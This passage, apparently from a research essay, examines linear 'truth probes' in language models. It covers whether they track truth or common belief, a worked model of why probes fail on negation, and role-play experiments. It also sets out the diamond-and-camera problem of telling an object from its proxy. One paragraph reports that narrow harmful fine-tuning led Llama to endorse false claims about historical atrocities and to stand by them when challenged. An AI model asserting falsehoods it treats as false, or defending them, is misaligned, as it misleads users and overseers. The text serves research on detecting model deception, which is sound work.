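Researchers have built simple reporters of this kind for language models by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argued that such probes might pick up another property, such as being commonly believed. One method, by Burns and colleagues, uses no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. Common belief fits this pattern as well as truth does, because when most people accept a claim, most people usually reject its negation.

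Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes trained on ordinary statements could fail on negated ones. A later method, which Bürger and colleagues developed, explains how this can happen. They model the activations for a statement as

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose $t_G$ has length 1, $t_P$ has length 2 and they are at right angles. A probe trained only on ordinary statements would point along $t_G + t_P$. After subtracting the average, a true ordinary statement scores 1 + 4 = 5, but a true negated statement scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe calls it false. Reading only $t_G$ avoids the error.

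*Social Priors* (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-32B and found a direction that separated true from false perfectly for both kinds of statement. In 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, a true statement still scored higher than a false one 94% to 100% of the time. But when the threshold let through only 1% of false statements, typically only half of the true ones passed. One direction also may not cover every subject. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a newer proposal that models have a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain.

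These results address the complaint about negation better than the one about common belief, because in most test sets the true statements are also the ones people believe. To separate truth from common belief, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin and tested false claims that people of the time accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

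After fine-tuning, the model stayed in character almost perfectly, but the probe scored these old errors at only 0.43, just 0.05 higher than before. So the probe was not simply tracking what the character would say. But the earlier score of about 0.38 is high for false statements, as we would expect if the probe partly tracks how often people have asserted something. When the model played a character, the probe also scored the old errors differently from other false claims that the character would have rejected. A probe that tracked only truth would score both alike. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track a property related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

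The other experiment counts against the idea that the probe detects only common belief. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly across many subjects. In Llama, such training raised the score for falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28, though public opinion hadn't changed. When challenged, this model stood by 56% of the false claims in a wider test, while the character-trained model stood by only 14% of its old errors. The probe therefore seems to detect something about what the model treats as true, mixed with other things.

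### Cases that separate an object from its proxy

All these disputes turn on finding a case in which the object and its proxy differ, and in which somebody knows the right label.

| Object | Proxy | A case where they differ | Can anyone label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | A small dark speck | A pellet on a thread | Yes |
| A true statement | A commonly believed one | "People use only 10% of their brains" | Yes |
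| The diamond | The camera image | Staff remove the diamond and put up a photograph | Yes |
| The diamond | What the best-informed person would conclude | A theft that nobody could detect | No |

In the first three cases, the researcher can examine the state to see which description fits. If it is as active for the photograph as for the diamond, it stands for the image, at least for predicting what the system will do. If it is inactive for the photograph, it doesn't stand for the image, but it might still stand for another proxy, such as what a well-informed member of staff would conclude, since the staff know about the photograph.

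Better test cases can rule out proxies based on what better-informed people would believe. For example, one team could fool a second team about where the diamond is and keep a record of its real location. But someone has to know the answer in every such case, so these tests can't distinguish the diamond's location from what the best-informed person would conclude. Truth probes have the same limit. Researchers can use popular myths to test whether a probe tracks truth or common belief. To distinguish truth from expert opinion, they would need claims that experts get wrong, which nobody can yet label.

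Researchers can still test how a probe generalizes. They could deliberately fool the people labeling the data in some cases, train the probe on those labels, and then check its answers against the facts. If the probe was right where the labels were wrong, it would not be copying the labelers' beliefs. Its accuracy on thefts that nobody could detect would still have to be extrapolated from its accuracy on detectable ones.
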